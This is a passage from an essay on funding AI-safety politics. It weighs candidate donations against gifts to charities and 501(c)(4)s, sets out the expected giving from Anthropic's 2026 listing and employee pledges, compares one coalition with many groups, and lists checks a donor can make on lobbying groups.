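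Advisers could help test the claim by publishing their full list of recommendations after each election, with the odds they gave each candidate beforehand, so that donors don't hear only about the winners. Campaigns could show advertisements in randomly chosen areas to measure what each extra vote costs. The value of a winner is harder to measure, but Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel are about to enter Congress, and donors can compare their work on AI with that of other new Democrats. The best 501(c)(4)s also set a high standard for comparison. The Secure AI Project, for example, co-sponsored SB 53. Until someone does this work, the five-times figure is an informed guess about a few opportunities in late 2025.

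### Who should give what?

The best gift depends partly on who is giving. Dustin Moskovitz can legally give a candidate no more than a software engineer can, so big donors can't make the engineer's contribution unnecessary. Foundations also can't pay for a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying. But if the engineer gives $7,000 to a research laboratory, she adds to a field in which Coefficient Giving alone spent $157 million in 2025. For this reason, one donor who had supported Carrick Flynn in 2022 decided to make political gifts his main form of giving. He had also learned from Flynn's defeat to look for candidates who had already won a local election.

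A large foundation also has more to lose from a political scandal. Suppose it funds $150 million of research a year, and a political grant carries a 1% chance of a scandal that would make a tenth of a year's research useless. The expected harm is $150,000, which could outweigh the benefit of a small grant. An engineer with no grantees doesn't face this risk. The foundation may therefore be right to turn down a group that she should support, even if they agree about how good the group is.

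This argument fails if the foundation counts on individuals to fund political work and they don't. A foundation that stays out of politics can at least check whether anyone else is funding it. It can also give general support to charities that do some lobbying, which carries less risk than funding a campaign.

Some individuals should also hold back, because gifts to candidates are public and an administration may refuse to hire people who gave to the other party. When Stein-Perlman shared someone else's essay, *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), he wrote that the benefits of a large gift outweigh this risk for almost everyone. But he advised people who might work in a Republican administration to think before giving to Democrats. He also suggested that anyone planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more, presumably because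 even a small gift leaves a public record.

Bores's supporter proposed a rule for deciding whether to give. A researcher multiplies the chance that she will seek a government job by her value there as a fraction of the value of having Bores in Congress. If she has a 10% chance of seeking such a job and would be 3% as valuable, the result is 0.3%. The supporter thought a technical researcher should give if the result was below 2%, and a policy specialist if it was below 1%, because political appointees are more likely to check a policy specialist's donations. Few people can estimate their own value this way, but the rule explains why a programmer might give and a junior analyst at a nonpartisan think tank might not.

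### The money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an initial price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of future giving, valued here at share prices between $83 and $95.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
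| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $23 billion + $53 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Mostly within a year, if they keep the pledge |

The founders' pledge isn't legally binding. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they have to schedule sales in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell.

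Nan Ransohoff's estimate for the leading American AI companies implies at least $37 billion a year in new giving, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Alexander Berger gave Smith a similar figure of about $40 billion, if donors spend 10% of their assets each year. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than 10% of all American giving.

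These figures are more likely to be too high than too low for the next year or two. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, and Greg Brockman said only that he thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Donor-advised funds don't have to pay out anything in a given year. Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare groups also hope to benefit.

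Much of the pledged money appears to be set aside for charities, so it can't pay for a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying or for candidates. It will probably make research money more plentiful, while unrestricted personal money will stay scarce. In the worked comparison, if the chance that somebody else would fund the research rises from 50% to 80%, the research grant's net benefit falls from $530,000 to $212,000.

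Anthropic's match, however, gives some of its employees a reason to favor charities. The company adds three shares for each share that a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each share from a newer employee. If the match covers only gifts to charities, a longer-serving employee who can still use it turns $1 of shares into $4 for charity. Tax rules already make a gift of shares that have risen sharply go about 1.8 times as far at a charity as at a 501(c)(4). With the match as well, the 501(c)(4) would have to do roughly seven times as much good per dollar (4 × 1.8) to be the better choice, so this employee should probably use the match first. Employees who have used up their match can ignore it.

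Gifts to candidates could also grow a lot. If 1,000 eligible Anthropic employees gave one candidate the $3,500 maximum for a primary, the candidate would receive $3.5 million, about 19 times what Anthropic's staff had given Bores by March 2026. But opponents could easily attack a candidate who took that much from one company's employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, used his victory speech to promise that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies.

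Leicht advises future donors to write down now what they care about and what they would fund, before they can sell their shares. This gives experienced political staff a reason to start new groups. He compares it to an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Making the promise costs the donor almost nothing, but staff will want some assurance that she will keep it if the share price falls.

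### One coalition or many groups?

The new donors will also influence whether AI safety has one strong political coalition or many independent groups. Leicht wants many, partly because the donors disagree too much for a few existing groups to represent them all. Some want AI companies to keep their best models for internal use, others think public release is the only way to learn how to make them safe, and some want nationalisation.

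He adds that in the 2028 presidential primaries, an unconventional Republican might listen to a donor who worries about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would avoid anyone with ties to an AI company. Separate groups could make the case to each candidate in terms that candidate's voters accept. A few such groups already exist. One is Humans First Action, a conservative populist group that held town hall meetings in six states.

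Leicht also argues that once a group has won over a few politicians, more money would do more good at another group that can reach different ones. He is answering the argument for concentrating donations on one coalition, which holds that Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology and can't win without unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A donor should therefore back the coalition that includes these allies, or spend her money on something else, such as malaria nets.

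The midterms strengthened the case for concentrating money on fewer groups, since Democrats now control Congress. Concentration also makes practical sense because every new group needs lawyers, a director and people whom officials already trust. Such people are scarce, so five weak groups could easily achieve less than one good one.

Suppose $10 million could fund either one group with a 30% chance of getting a law passed or five groups with a 10% chance each. If the five succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so spreading the money is better. But if they succeed or fail together, for example because a presidential veto would stop them all, the chance is only 10%, which is lower than the single group's 30%. Groups with the same donors, staff and message are likely to fail together.

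The right choice may also depend on the donor's goal. A broad alliance blocked preemption twice in 2025, which only required its members to agree on what they opposed. Passing a federal law takes Republican support, and many of the alliance's members would reject the compromises needed to win it. Since the existing coalition has tens of millions of dollars, a donor who wants a federal law probably adds more by funding a capable group outside it. She also has to accept less control. Leicht warns that good political staff won't take tactical orders from funders.

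### What can a donor check?

Lobbying happens mostly in private, so a donor can't observe much of it directly. But she can check several things before she gives:

- Does anyone in charge have senior political experience? Running a committee's staff or getting a bill passed counts for more than a famous university. She can ask people who worked with the group's leaders in government, including someone from the other party.
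- Does the group work with both parties? Its staff and the sponsors of the bills it supports are better evidence than the word "bipartisan" on its website. A group that works with only one party can still be a good choice if other groups cover the other.
- Is it accurate? She can take the group's latest briefing paper, pick three claims and look up the original sources.
- Does it have a specific request? The group should be able to name a bill or a rule, the words it wants to change and the compromise it would accept.

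A long public record of meetings is weaker evidence. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, and one donor called it his favourite lobbying group because it writes so much about its work. Openness makes a group easier to judge, but a donor who looks only at published activity will overlook a quiet group that changed a bill. She can ask such a group to tell her privately which words it changed and to introduce her to a staffer who can confirm it.

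Finally, the donor can ask what the group would do with her gift that it couldn't do otherwise. "Hire a Republican lobbyist in March" is a useful answer, because she can check in April whether the group did so.
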